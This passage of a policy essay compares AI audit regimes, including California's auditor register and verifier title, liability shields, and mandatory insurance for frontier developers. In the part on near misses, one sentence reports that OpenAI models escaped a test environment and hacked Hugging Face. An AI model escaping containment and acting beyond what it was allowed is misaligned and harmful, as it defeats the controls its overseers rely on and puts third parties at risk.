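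The duties during an audit are stricter than the entry requirements. An auditor may not take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate a system or process it helped build. Its report must set out the audit's scope, results and limits, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any important evidence it could not get. Someone must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

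These duties would be very useful to a hospital if it could see the report, but the auditor has to give it only to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A developer can therefore tell customers that a registered auditor has examined its system without showing them the page on limitations. California requires a detailed report for the client but no disclosure of the result to the public, which is roughly the opposite of what Langenbucher proposes.

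The hospital's auditor might not need to register, because covered audits concern only what is required to comply with state law. Testing how often software finds tumours, so that the developer can advertise the result, is probably not a covered audit. An unregistered firm could then sell the kind of audit that hospitals rely on most.

### Supervision by complaint

AB 1405 relies on people to report auditors' misconduct, which anyone may do through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The act sets no fines of its own and does not provide for routine inspections like those German notaries undergo.

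The developer is unlikely to object to a lenient audit, and the hospital has probably never seen the report, so any complaint will probably come from the auditor's own staff. The act forbids auditors to stop employees from going to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency with reasonable evidence that the auditor is breaking the rules, and it forbids retaliation. This may be the most valuable clause in the act, because an engineer who knows that her firm skipped half the tests would be the agency's best witness. The clause does not cover the developer's employees, though, and at PIP the people who knew about the gel worked for the manufacturer.

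The act treats accountants separately. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its own professional standards counts as meeting the act's rules on independence. It also counts as meeting the rules on the contents of reports if its report covers the required subjects. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it informs the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession that has thought about independence for decades. But an accountancy licence is weak evidence that its holder can test a neural network, and the Board may have few people able to judge whether a test was adequate.

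### What the amendments took out

Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within twelve months of auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so even a lead auditor could start negotiating as soon as the work ends. An auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it during the audit, even if no one has mentioned a job.

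The enacted text keeps a narrower bar on moving from a developer to an auditor. The earlier text barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The enacted text applies only to individuals who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. For example, a developer's former sales manager may audit it within weeks of leaving, but an engineer who built the audited system may not.

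Two smaller deletions matter for anyone who wants to challenge an audit. The earlier bill expressly prohibited knowing misrepresentations in audit reports, but the enacted version has no such clause. The earlier bill also required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they followed recognised standards. Now auditors need only refer to the standards they use. The amendments also added provisions, including the ban on auditors evaluating their own work, the section on limitations and the agency's power to investigate.

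### The voluntary title

SB 813's independent verification organisation (IVO) scheme is voluntary for both auditors and developers. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

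A designated IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes any funding changes relevant to its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years. This comes closer to Langenbucher's published methods than anything in AB 1405.

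The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the technology best, but they would be helping to decide who is fit to examine them. Including engineers from competitors should stop any one company from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but it does less to prevent criteria that suit all of them.

The legislature dropped the bill's original legal protection for certified developers and a later plan for a state commission to develop AI audit standards. The agency must now identify and consider standards that others have published.

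Neither California law gives an injured person a claim against an auditor. AB 1405 provides for removal and referral, and under SB 813, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. The patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and the narrow Californian rule from *Bily*. AB 1405 could still help her indirectly, because it requires the auditor to keep its working papers for ten years, and her lawyer could try to obtain them.

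### Compulsory audits in Illinois and New York City

California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to commission annual audits, starting a year before California's register of auditors opens. Even after it opens, an auditor who does only the Illinois audits would probably not need to register, because California's act appears to cover only audits about Californian law.

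New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools but does not license the auditors, so an employer could lawfully hire a brand-new firm. The law bars auditors who helped develop the tool or who work for the employer or the vendor. The employer or employment agency must publish a summary of the latest results on its website.

The audit centres on an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Langenbucher observes that this measure catches some kinds of discrimination and misses others. For instance, a tool could select men and women at the same rate and still reject the best-qualified women. An auditor could follow the law exactly and not notice this, and licensing auditors would not help unless the licensing body also required a better test.

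### Is it too early to license auditors?

The Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce object that California is licensing auditors before there are agreed standards for them to apply. A state can examine an accountant because accountants largely agree on how to audit accounts. If experts still disagree about how to test an AI system, the state has no agreed method on which to examine auditors, and a licence may give an untested method official standing. AB 1405 allows for this possibility by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

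Europe's experience supports the objection. The European Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, according to European Parliament Research. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the EU had delayed its high-risk rules partly because the others were not ready. Some people in the field also have doubts about accreditation. Langenbucher cites a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which respondents supported compulsory audits but showed little enthusiasm for accrediting auditors.

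But many of the rules do not depend on technical standards. Even if an authority does not know the best way to measure bias, it can forbid auditors to examine their own work or take payment for a favourable result, and it can require them to keep records and list the tests they did not run. Auditing firms are choosing their business models now, and if the authority waits until they earn half their income from consulting, a ban on it will be much harder to pass.

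Waiting for standards could also take a long time, since standards usually grow out of practice. If auditors keep their methods private, nobody can compare them and agreement will come slowly. This is the best argument for Langenbucher's publication rule, which would help produce the standards that the critics want in place first. California allows auditors to redact so much of their procedures that its register may not serve this purpose well.

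The objection is much stronger against the IVO title. By January 2028, the agency must set criteria for expertise in assessing AI risk, possibly before experts agree on any. The enacted law also still lacks the minimum requirements that the Business Software Alliance wanted. The agency could reduce the problem by granting the title for particular kinds of test, as EU designations cover particular types of AI. A firm might then be a verified tester of medical imaging software, a claim the state might be able to check.

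## The case for competing licensed verifiers and legal protection for certified developers

A government that lacks the expertise to test AI systems may also be bad at writing detailed rules for the people who test them. Some lawyers and policy writers therefore propose that it license private verifiers and let them compete for developers' business. Some would also give developers who pass limited protection from lawsuits.

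### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has worked on the idea with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls this model *regulatory markets*. The government sets the outcome it wants, for example that scan-reading software should miss no more than one tumour in twenty. It licenses several private regulators, and every developer must hire one. Each regulator chooses its own methods, and the government holds it responsible for the result. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that opposes the model, explains the reasoning behind it. Legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and their rules go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their standards.

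Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, calls his version *private governance*. Hiring a verifier is optional, but a developer who passes gains protection from tort claims, which include negligence suits. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned this version into model legislation.

Supporters also think lawsuits give developers poor guidance. MeriTalk, a news site, reports a scenario from Andrew Freedman of Fathom in which a jury has to examine what a developer of driving software did ten years earlier and decide whether it was careless. With certification, developers would know in advance what counts as careful. For instance, a company making software that reads scans would know before launch how many makes of scanner it had to test.

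Ball also argues, in replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI companies and that firms tend to ignore risks of that size. He compares them to the chipmaker TSMC, which by his account sees little point in planning for an invasion of Taiwan because an invasion would ruin it anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that liability alone can prevent catastrophes, since a company worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion claim than from a $1 billion one. But it supports adding other checks, and Ball needs a further argument for removing liability. He argues that courts could badly harm AI development by mishandling smaller claims, for little gain.

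Ball would limit his proposal to digital goods because he expects ordinary liability to work for robots and self-driving cars. Freedman, however, uses a self-driving car as the example of liability failing.

### Immunity, presumption or evidence

California's SB 813 began in 2025 with the strongest protection. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, explains that the attorney general would have designated private bodies, later called IVOs, to certify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. A certificate in force on the day of the injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

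The defence also protected those who deployed a certified system. If the AI scan reader was certified when it missed the patient's tumour, the patient could not recover damages from the developer or the hospital, even if the hospital's radiologists had already noticed that it was missing tumours. In the committee's example, a company puts certified driving software on the road despite serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

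In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to a weaker form, a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer had taken due care. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the patient overcame that assumption with evidence. The hospital would get no protection.

The presumption of care may help developers less than it seems to. A patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would matter mainly if judges demanded stronger proof than usual. If she could sue over a defective product without proving carelessness, the presumption might not help the developer at all.

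The weakest form of legal protection makes a certificate evidence that a jury may weigh. Jurors would hear that a verifier had passed the software, and also that nobody had tested it on the patient's type of scanner. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group that opposed the 2025 bill, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. If that is right, this protection gives developers little they don't already have.

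This is awkward for a voluntary scheme, because developers will pay for a certificate only if it is worth more than it costs. One reader warned Ball that AI companies might skip the scheme if they were not afraid of being sued. A strong legal shield would attract developers by taking claims away from victims, so a shield weak enough to leave those claims alone might attract hardly anyone.

### The laws and bills so far

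An amended version of SB 813 became law in September 2026 without the liability shield, and under it an audit counts only as evidence. AI Frontiers' essay, from August 2026, describes SB 813 as a failed bill.

Connecticut also chose to treat certification as evidence, in a broad AI law that Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates to 27 May 2026. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot scheduled to run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Developers can use their certificates only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not against the attorney general or a state agency, and only for harms within the verifier's approved scope. For example, a certificate from a verifier approved to check for privacy leaks could not help a developer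 whose software had missed a tumour. Developers lose the benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier on something important or ignored a correction it required.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, eighteen months after it starts. That is enough time to count the developers who signed up, but probably not enough to learn whether verified software is safer. A reader of Ball's newsletter who works in mortgage finance pointed out that bad loans can take years to fail, and it could take as long to discover that scan-reading software misses early tumours.

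Virginia considered licensing verifiers and decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as introduced in January, would have licensed each IVO only for the risks it had shown it could check, and it offered certified developers no protection in court. In February, a committee offered a substitute that replaced the licence with a study. The final bill passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which announced the governor's signature on 13 April. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether AI risks can be measured and, if it favours a framework, which agency could run the licensing. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

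The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make verifiers compulsory, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. It is still pending in December and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

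Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each of these developers would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make a bad report hard to hide. The bill would also stop states from placing new auditing duties on developers in this area, so it would probably displace the Illinois audit mandate.

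### Who sets the standard?

Hadfield's plan depends on the government setting the outcomes, and none of these measures quite does that. In Connecticut, the verifier proposes an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the verifier. Virginia's original bill worked much the same way. The 2025 version of SB 813 even prohibited the attorney general from modifying a verifier's plan.

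The FRONTIER Act does set an outcome, but that outcome is very hard to verify. The Act treats risk as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A verifier can count missed tumours, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits to science outweigh a small chance that it helps someone build a weapon. CDT notes that there is little agreement even on what the key risks are.

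Ball's reader from the mortgage business drew a useful comparison with mortgage lending. Since 2010, American law has protected lenders from certain claims if a loan meets set requirements on paperwork, fees and the borrower's debt relative to income. A lender or a judge can check the loan file against those requirements. AI verifiers have no requirements that concrete yet, so legal protection for developers would depend mostly on the verifier's judgement.

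The clauses on independence also leave many details unsettled. The 2025 California bill directed the attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but set no threshold and had verifiers audit their own independence. The amendments agreed in April would have required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and make verifiers disclose their certification income. Connecticut asks applicants for their own conflict-of-interest policies. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the rules to the Commerce Department and also relies partly on self-audits. For a separate yearly compliance audit, it bars paying the auditor based on the result. It has no such clause for IVOs, although the developer hires both the auditor and the IVO. A later section covers the evidence on attesters paid by their clients.

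### How a victim could lose both defendants

The main objection to this model is that a certificate could protect the developer while nobody holds the verifier accountable. The California committee expected verifiers to compete by lowering their standards, and pointed out that the only penalty for a bad verifier was losing its designation. It also feared that companies using certified software would avoid looking for dangers, since knowing about a danger could make a later injury look intentional.

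The form of legal protection affects how strongly verifiers compete on leniency. Suppose the maker of the scan reader expects $10 million in claims. One verifier demands $4 million of extra testing before issuing a certificate, and another demands $500,000. If either certificate blocks every claim, the developer saves $3.5 million by choosing the lenient verifier. If certificates are only evidence, the strict verifier may be worth the extra money, because the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the lenient one passes everyone.

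There may also be little competition at first. Fathom, which sponsored the 2025 bill, told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify, including Fathom. With so few verifiers, developers would find it harder to choose a lenient one, but competition would also do less to improve the tests, which was the reason for having a market.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would apparently have protected both the developer and the verifier from liability. The committee read the bill's defence as protecting any party, which would include the verifier, and thought the pedestrian's family might have nobody left to sue but the attorney general, who had designated the verifier. The presumption agreed in April protected only developers. Connecticut's section on the pilot and Virginia's original bill do not mention the verifier's own liability.

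The FRONTIER Act leaves developers liable but makes licensed verifiers almost immune from claims over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines. A verifier that follows the bill's requirements and the department's rules and guidance cannot be guilty of it.

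Because the exception covers only death and injury, a hospital group that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack run by an AI model could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had knowingly falsified its report. The bill forbids deliberate misstatements, and a dishonest verifier would lose its licence, but the fines in the bill's section on verification apply to developers.

Supporters could fairly answer that the victims would still have a claim against one of the richest companies in the world. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from an audit and could hardly pay for a catastrophe. But a state could later pass a shield like the one California dropped. The federal FRONTIER Act would probably not prevent this, because it stops states from adding certain duties for developers, and a shield removes duties. Victims of a catastrophe in that state could then lose both defendants through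 two separate laws, though neither legislature chose that result.

### Revocation, retroactive liability and audits of verifiers

Supporters rely mainly on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers refine their methods while letting the government revoke their licences if their work fails in practice. The grounds for revocation vary considerably. Virginia's original bill required it if a verified system caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, though the state could allow time to fix the problem. Connecticut allows it only if the harm reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. The FRONTIER Act requires it when verified models fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

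The FRONTIER Act's rule looks the best of these because it gives a verifier a strong reason to put bad findings in writing. Virginia's rule would have punished careful verifiers for bad luck, which might have made them refuse the riskiest systems, which most need checking.

Ball would go further and strip legal protection from every developer a verifier had certified if a state revoked that verifier's licence. This could partly reverse the race to the bottom, since a careful developer would not want to share a verifier with reckless ones. It would work only if developers could tell which verifiers were lenient and believed the state would act. Ball acknowledges that revocation would be very expensive for a state and that the harm would have to be "quite bad". If a verifier had certified thirty developers and one caused harm, the other twenty-nine would all lobby against revocation. A state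 would be unlikely to revoke a licence over a single injury, such as one patient's missed tumour.

A second reply is to restore the victim's claim afterwards. Ball suggests making developers retroactively liable for harms serious enough that they lose their certificates. The 2025 California bill did not allow this, because its defence depended only on whether the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. Groups opposing the bill complained that the defence would apply even if the state was already removing the verifier's designation.

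Retroactive liability would help most after a large and obvious failure. For smaller harms, the victim's right to sue would depend on an agency deciding to act, perhaps years later. Retroactive liability also makes the certificate less valuable to developers. One reader asked Ball what would happen if a certified AI agent cheated elderly people out of millions of dollars. If the company stayed immune, the victims would get nothing, but if it lost its certificate and had to pay, certification would not have removed much of its risk. Ball replied that the outcome would depend on the facts, and that such a failure would probably indicate malfeasance by the developer.

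Ball also raised the option of replacing immunity with a rebuttable presumption when the harm exceeds a certain size. Victims of large harms would then not have to wait for an agency to act, but he conceded that someone would have to estimate the damages before the trial that normally determines them.

The remaining reply is to audit the verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act goes furthest in this direction. Under the Act, the Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and could see the verifier's unredacted reports and supporting materials. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. These checks have a large advantage over revocation and retroactive liability because they don't depend on a disaster happening first.

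Checking verifiers' work requires officials who understand the tests, and the government's lack of such people was the original argument for private verifiers. But rerunning a test takes less skill than inventing one, so a small technical office could probably recheck a sample of each verifier's work. A verifier's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks would be harder to check, because there is no test to rerun.

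## The case for putting insurers in the attester's place

A licensed verifier that passes a dangerous AI system may lose its licence, but it usually doesn't pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in AI Frontiers that this makes verifiers the wrong party to do the checking, since the developers who pay them can shop for a lenient one. An insurer has promised to pay for the harm caused by a developer it covers. It loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk, and loses the developer to a competing insurer if its estimate is too high.

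Weil would therefore require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance, without giving them protection from liability in return. Victims would still sue the developer, and the insurer would pay under its contract whether or not it had inspected carefully. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect the Act's licensed verifiers to insurance.

### From inspection to premium

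The scheme starts with a law that sets a minimum amount of cover. Without one, a developer has little reason to insure against losses larger than its total assets. The government would also check that insurers are solvent. Neither task requires officials to know which AI models are safe.

Before selling a policy, the insurer examines the developer, a process called underwriting. It looks at how capable the models are, how they did in safety tests and who will use them. It can hire an outside lab to run the tests, in which case the lab works for the insurer, which loses money if the results are wrong.

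The insurer bases the premium on what it finds. Suppose it expects the developer of a scan reader to cause $2 million in claims a year, and charges $2.4 million. If its tests suggest that fixing a weakness on portable scanners would halve the claims, it might offer to cut the premium to $1.2 million. The developer then gains from any fix that costs less than $1.2 million a year. If a system is hard to evaluate, the insurer adds a charge for the uncertainty, and Weil calls this charge "a tax on opacity and misalignment".

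An insurer can also refuse cover, or make it conditional on repairs. If insurance is mandatory, a developer that no insurer will accept has to change its plans. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, so ordinary updates would not require a new policy. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download the model, would require a new assessment.

Insurers learn from claims which faults are expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to develop new safety measures. Deaths then fell sharply, and cover became easier to get.

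Insurance also has a cost for safety, since a developer that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. One common remedy is a deductible, which leaves the developer to pay the first part of every loss. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.)

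### The laboratory that fire insurers backed

In 1894, when electric wiring was new and dangerous, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It researched the hazards, wrote standards and certified equipment. Trout and colleagues report that insurers came to use its mark as a test for whether to offer cover, and that the law later adopted it.

Supporters of private verifiers also cite UL, because manufacturers now pay for its tests and people still trust its mark. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers. He argues that manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could injure, so they want an honest mark. This reasoning is weaker for a frontier model, which could harm a company that never bought it.

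Different kinds of insurance weaken the comparison between UL and Weil's proposal. Fire insurance generally pays the owner of a burned building even if nobody was at fault, so nearly every electrical fire in an insured building cost an insurer money. Liability insurance pays only when the developer owes someone damages, so many AI failures could hurt people without costing the insurer anything.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

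General insurers are mostly trying to get rid of AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions by September, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. Insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file for, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own.

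Many companies may not know whether their insurance covers AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) sat in policies that neither priced nor mentioned it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that, by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most brokers' clients had not checked their policies.

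A few specialists sell insurance for the AI risks that general insurers are excluding. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An outside firm audits the vendor once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to get a policy this way. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

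CSIS puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million per customer. Armilla, which combines risk assessment with insurance, offers up to $25 million for losses such as those from false outputs and poor performance. In February it joined its policy to cyber cover from the insurer Chaucer, with rules for dividing a claim that involves both (Mixides, 2026, *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI*). Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays if a system falls short of an accuracy target agreed with the customer. That would suit a system that reads medical scans well, although the money goes to the policyholder and not to a patient with a missed tumour.

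New firms are still entering the market. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that had just raised $10 million, plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. CSIS also reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated, since ordinary policies already pay some AI claims.

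There is far too little cover, though, for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is paying it from its own funds.

### Whose money is behind AIUC-1?

AIUC-1 is the closest thing in operation to Weil's idea, but its structure is awkward. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC's founders respond that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

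This is a good answer only to the extent that AIUC pays claims with its own money. ElevenLabs said the certification allowed "leading insurers" to provide the cover, which suggests other companies carry at least part of the risk. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies for insurers whose capital pays the claims. Such firms would suffer if bad results drove those insurers away, but that resembles an auditor's concern for its reputation more than Weil's picture of an insurer paying for its own mistakes. If a vendor gets the certificate without buying the policy, no insurer's money is at risk.

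### Losses the premium leaves out

An insurer has reason to prevent only the losses it might pay for. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months of fees, and CSIS reports that other developers use similar terms. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a scan reader under such a contract and loses $4 million because of a fault, the developer's insurer has at most $200,000 at stake in the hospital's claim. The cap does not limit a claim by an injured patient, who has signed no such contract, but she still has to win her case before the insurer owes her anything.

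Near misses also cost insurers little. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped a test environment, but they touched no customer data. Weil uses the incident to argue that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment, also prevent catastrophes. That seems right, but an insurer that learned only from claims would barely notice the incident. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster the developer risked.

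Insurers generally lack the data to price AI risk. Known AI losses range from C$812 for false information from Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic, so an average means little. The technology also changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect past losses to be a poor guide to future ones and want insurers to rely on current tests of each system instead. Weil adds that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a loss record. They could do that by setting premiums cautiously, but such premiums are not necessarily accurate and may be the same for a safe developer as for a reckless one.

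Policy limits create a further gap between the harm a developer might cause and what its insurer would pay. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5 million a year, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $50,000. The insurer would gain almost nothing from an inspection that reduced the damage from $5 billion to $1 billion, because it would pay $50 million in either case. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect extreme risks and wants public oversight of those risks to continue.

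Finally, insurers may win customers by asking fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, found that this happened in cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Weil's claim that underpricing hurts the insurer that does it is more convincing for frequent losses than for rare ones. An insurer that skips inspections may undercut careful rivals for ten years before a disaster exposes it, and by then the managers who set the price may have left.

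CSIS argues from the history of cyber insurance that shared incident databases should be built and verifiers licensed before the AI market matures. CSIS may have an interest in this conclusion, since its research was sponsored by Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers. But a shortage of information did hurt cyber insurers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that most organisations did not have to report attacks such as ransomware, so insurers struggled to learn how often attacks happened or what they cost.

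### Pooled cover and a public backstop

Developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. As with the notaries' guarantee funds, each member would have a stake in the others' conduct.

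American nuclear power offers some evidence for this. The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in 1979 even though a conventional insurer already covered the industry's liability. Afterwards, plant operators set up an inspection body and a mutual insurer. A plant must now belong to the inspection body to buy cover from the mutual, and its inspection results affect its premiums. Trout (2025) credits this system with much better safety, but also stresses that federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence, so the improvement cannot all be due to the mutual.

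The nuclear history also casts doubt on shared residual liability, a simpler plan discussed by Weil and Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Under this plan, every frontier developer pays part of the bill for a catastrophe that one of them causes. Reactor operators had faced a similar duty since 1975, with payments due only after an accident. According to Trout, they began to police one another only after Three Mile Island had happened and they were paying premiums in advance.

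Even a mutual would have limits. Trout estimates that commercial insurance can bear at most about $20 billion. If five developers shared a loss of that size equally, each would owe $4 billion. Trout would also bar developers from meeting a mandate through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because the money at risk would stay within the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

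For losses above these limits, the proposals rely on investors and the government. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return for taking on the risk of a disaster. Trout and colleagues sketch a scheme in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool covers losses up to the low tens of billions, with the government as a backstop for both. They warn that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance has worked as a subsidy and weakened incentives to take care.

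Trout (2024) would charge developers for public cover through a fee on each training run, priced according to risk. That would reduce the subsidy, but to set the fee, the government would again need expert advice on which models are dangerous, a need that Weil's plan was meant to remove.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS cites a dispute worth about $1.4 billion over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack fell under an insurance exclusion for acts of war. The parties settled only in January 2024.

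### Insuring the developer or insuring the auditor

Requiring an auditor to carry insurance, as the EU does for notified bodies, gives much weaker incentives than making an insurer cover the developer. Suppose an auditor carefully tests medical-scan software on the six makes of scanner that the standard lists, and the software then fails on a seventh. Patients win $4 million from the developer. The developer's insurer pays, but the auditor and its insurer owe nothing, because the auditor was not negligent. So the developer's insurer has a reason to ask about the seventh make even if no standard mentions it, while the auditor's insurer has more reason to ask whether the auditor follows the standard and keeps good records.

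The developer's insurer is less useful as a source of information. It may cover a dangerous system if the premium is high enough, so a hospital that hears "insured for $25 million" learns only that an insurer accepted the risk at an unknown price. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them responsible for false ones. Insurers would then be attesters too, and courts would have to decide whether a hospital that relied on a careless assessment could sue.

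An insurer is also on the developer's side once a patient sues. If its inspectors wrote that nobody had tested portable scanners, their file could help her win money that the insurer would have to pay. The insurer therefore has a reason to keep such warnings out of writing, and Trout notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information. As one solution, the insurer could choose an outside auditor who must keep full records and send the hospital the same report the insurer receives.

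## Does it matter who chooses and pays the attester?

Most plans for AI audits let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Some people think this makes the audit unreliable from the start, while others think auditors will stay honest to protect their reputations, whoever pays them.

An auditor may refuse to pass a client's bad system in order to protect its reputation with other clients. Suppose it has twenty clients that each pay $200,000 a year. By passing one client's bad system, it keeps $200,000. If outsiders discover what it did and all its clients leave, it loses $4 million. Even a selfish auditor should refuse if the chance of discovery is above one in twenty.

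Critics think the client pays for the answer it wants. Discovery may be much less likely than one in twenty, and clients may not leave afterward, because a client that wants a pass doesn't mind an auditor known for giving them. Only clients pay the auditor, and its reputation among them differs from its reputation among the people who read its reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in western India. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.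 An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

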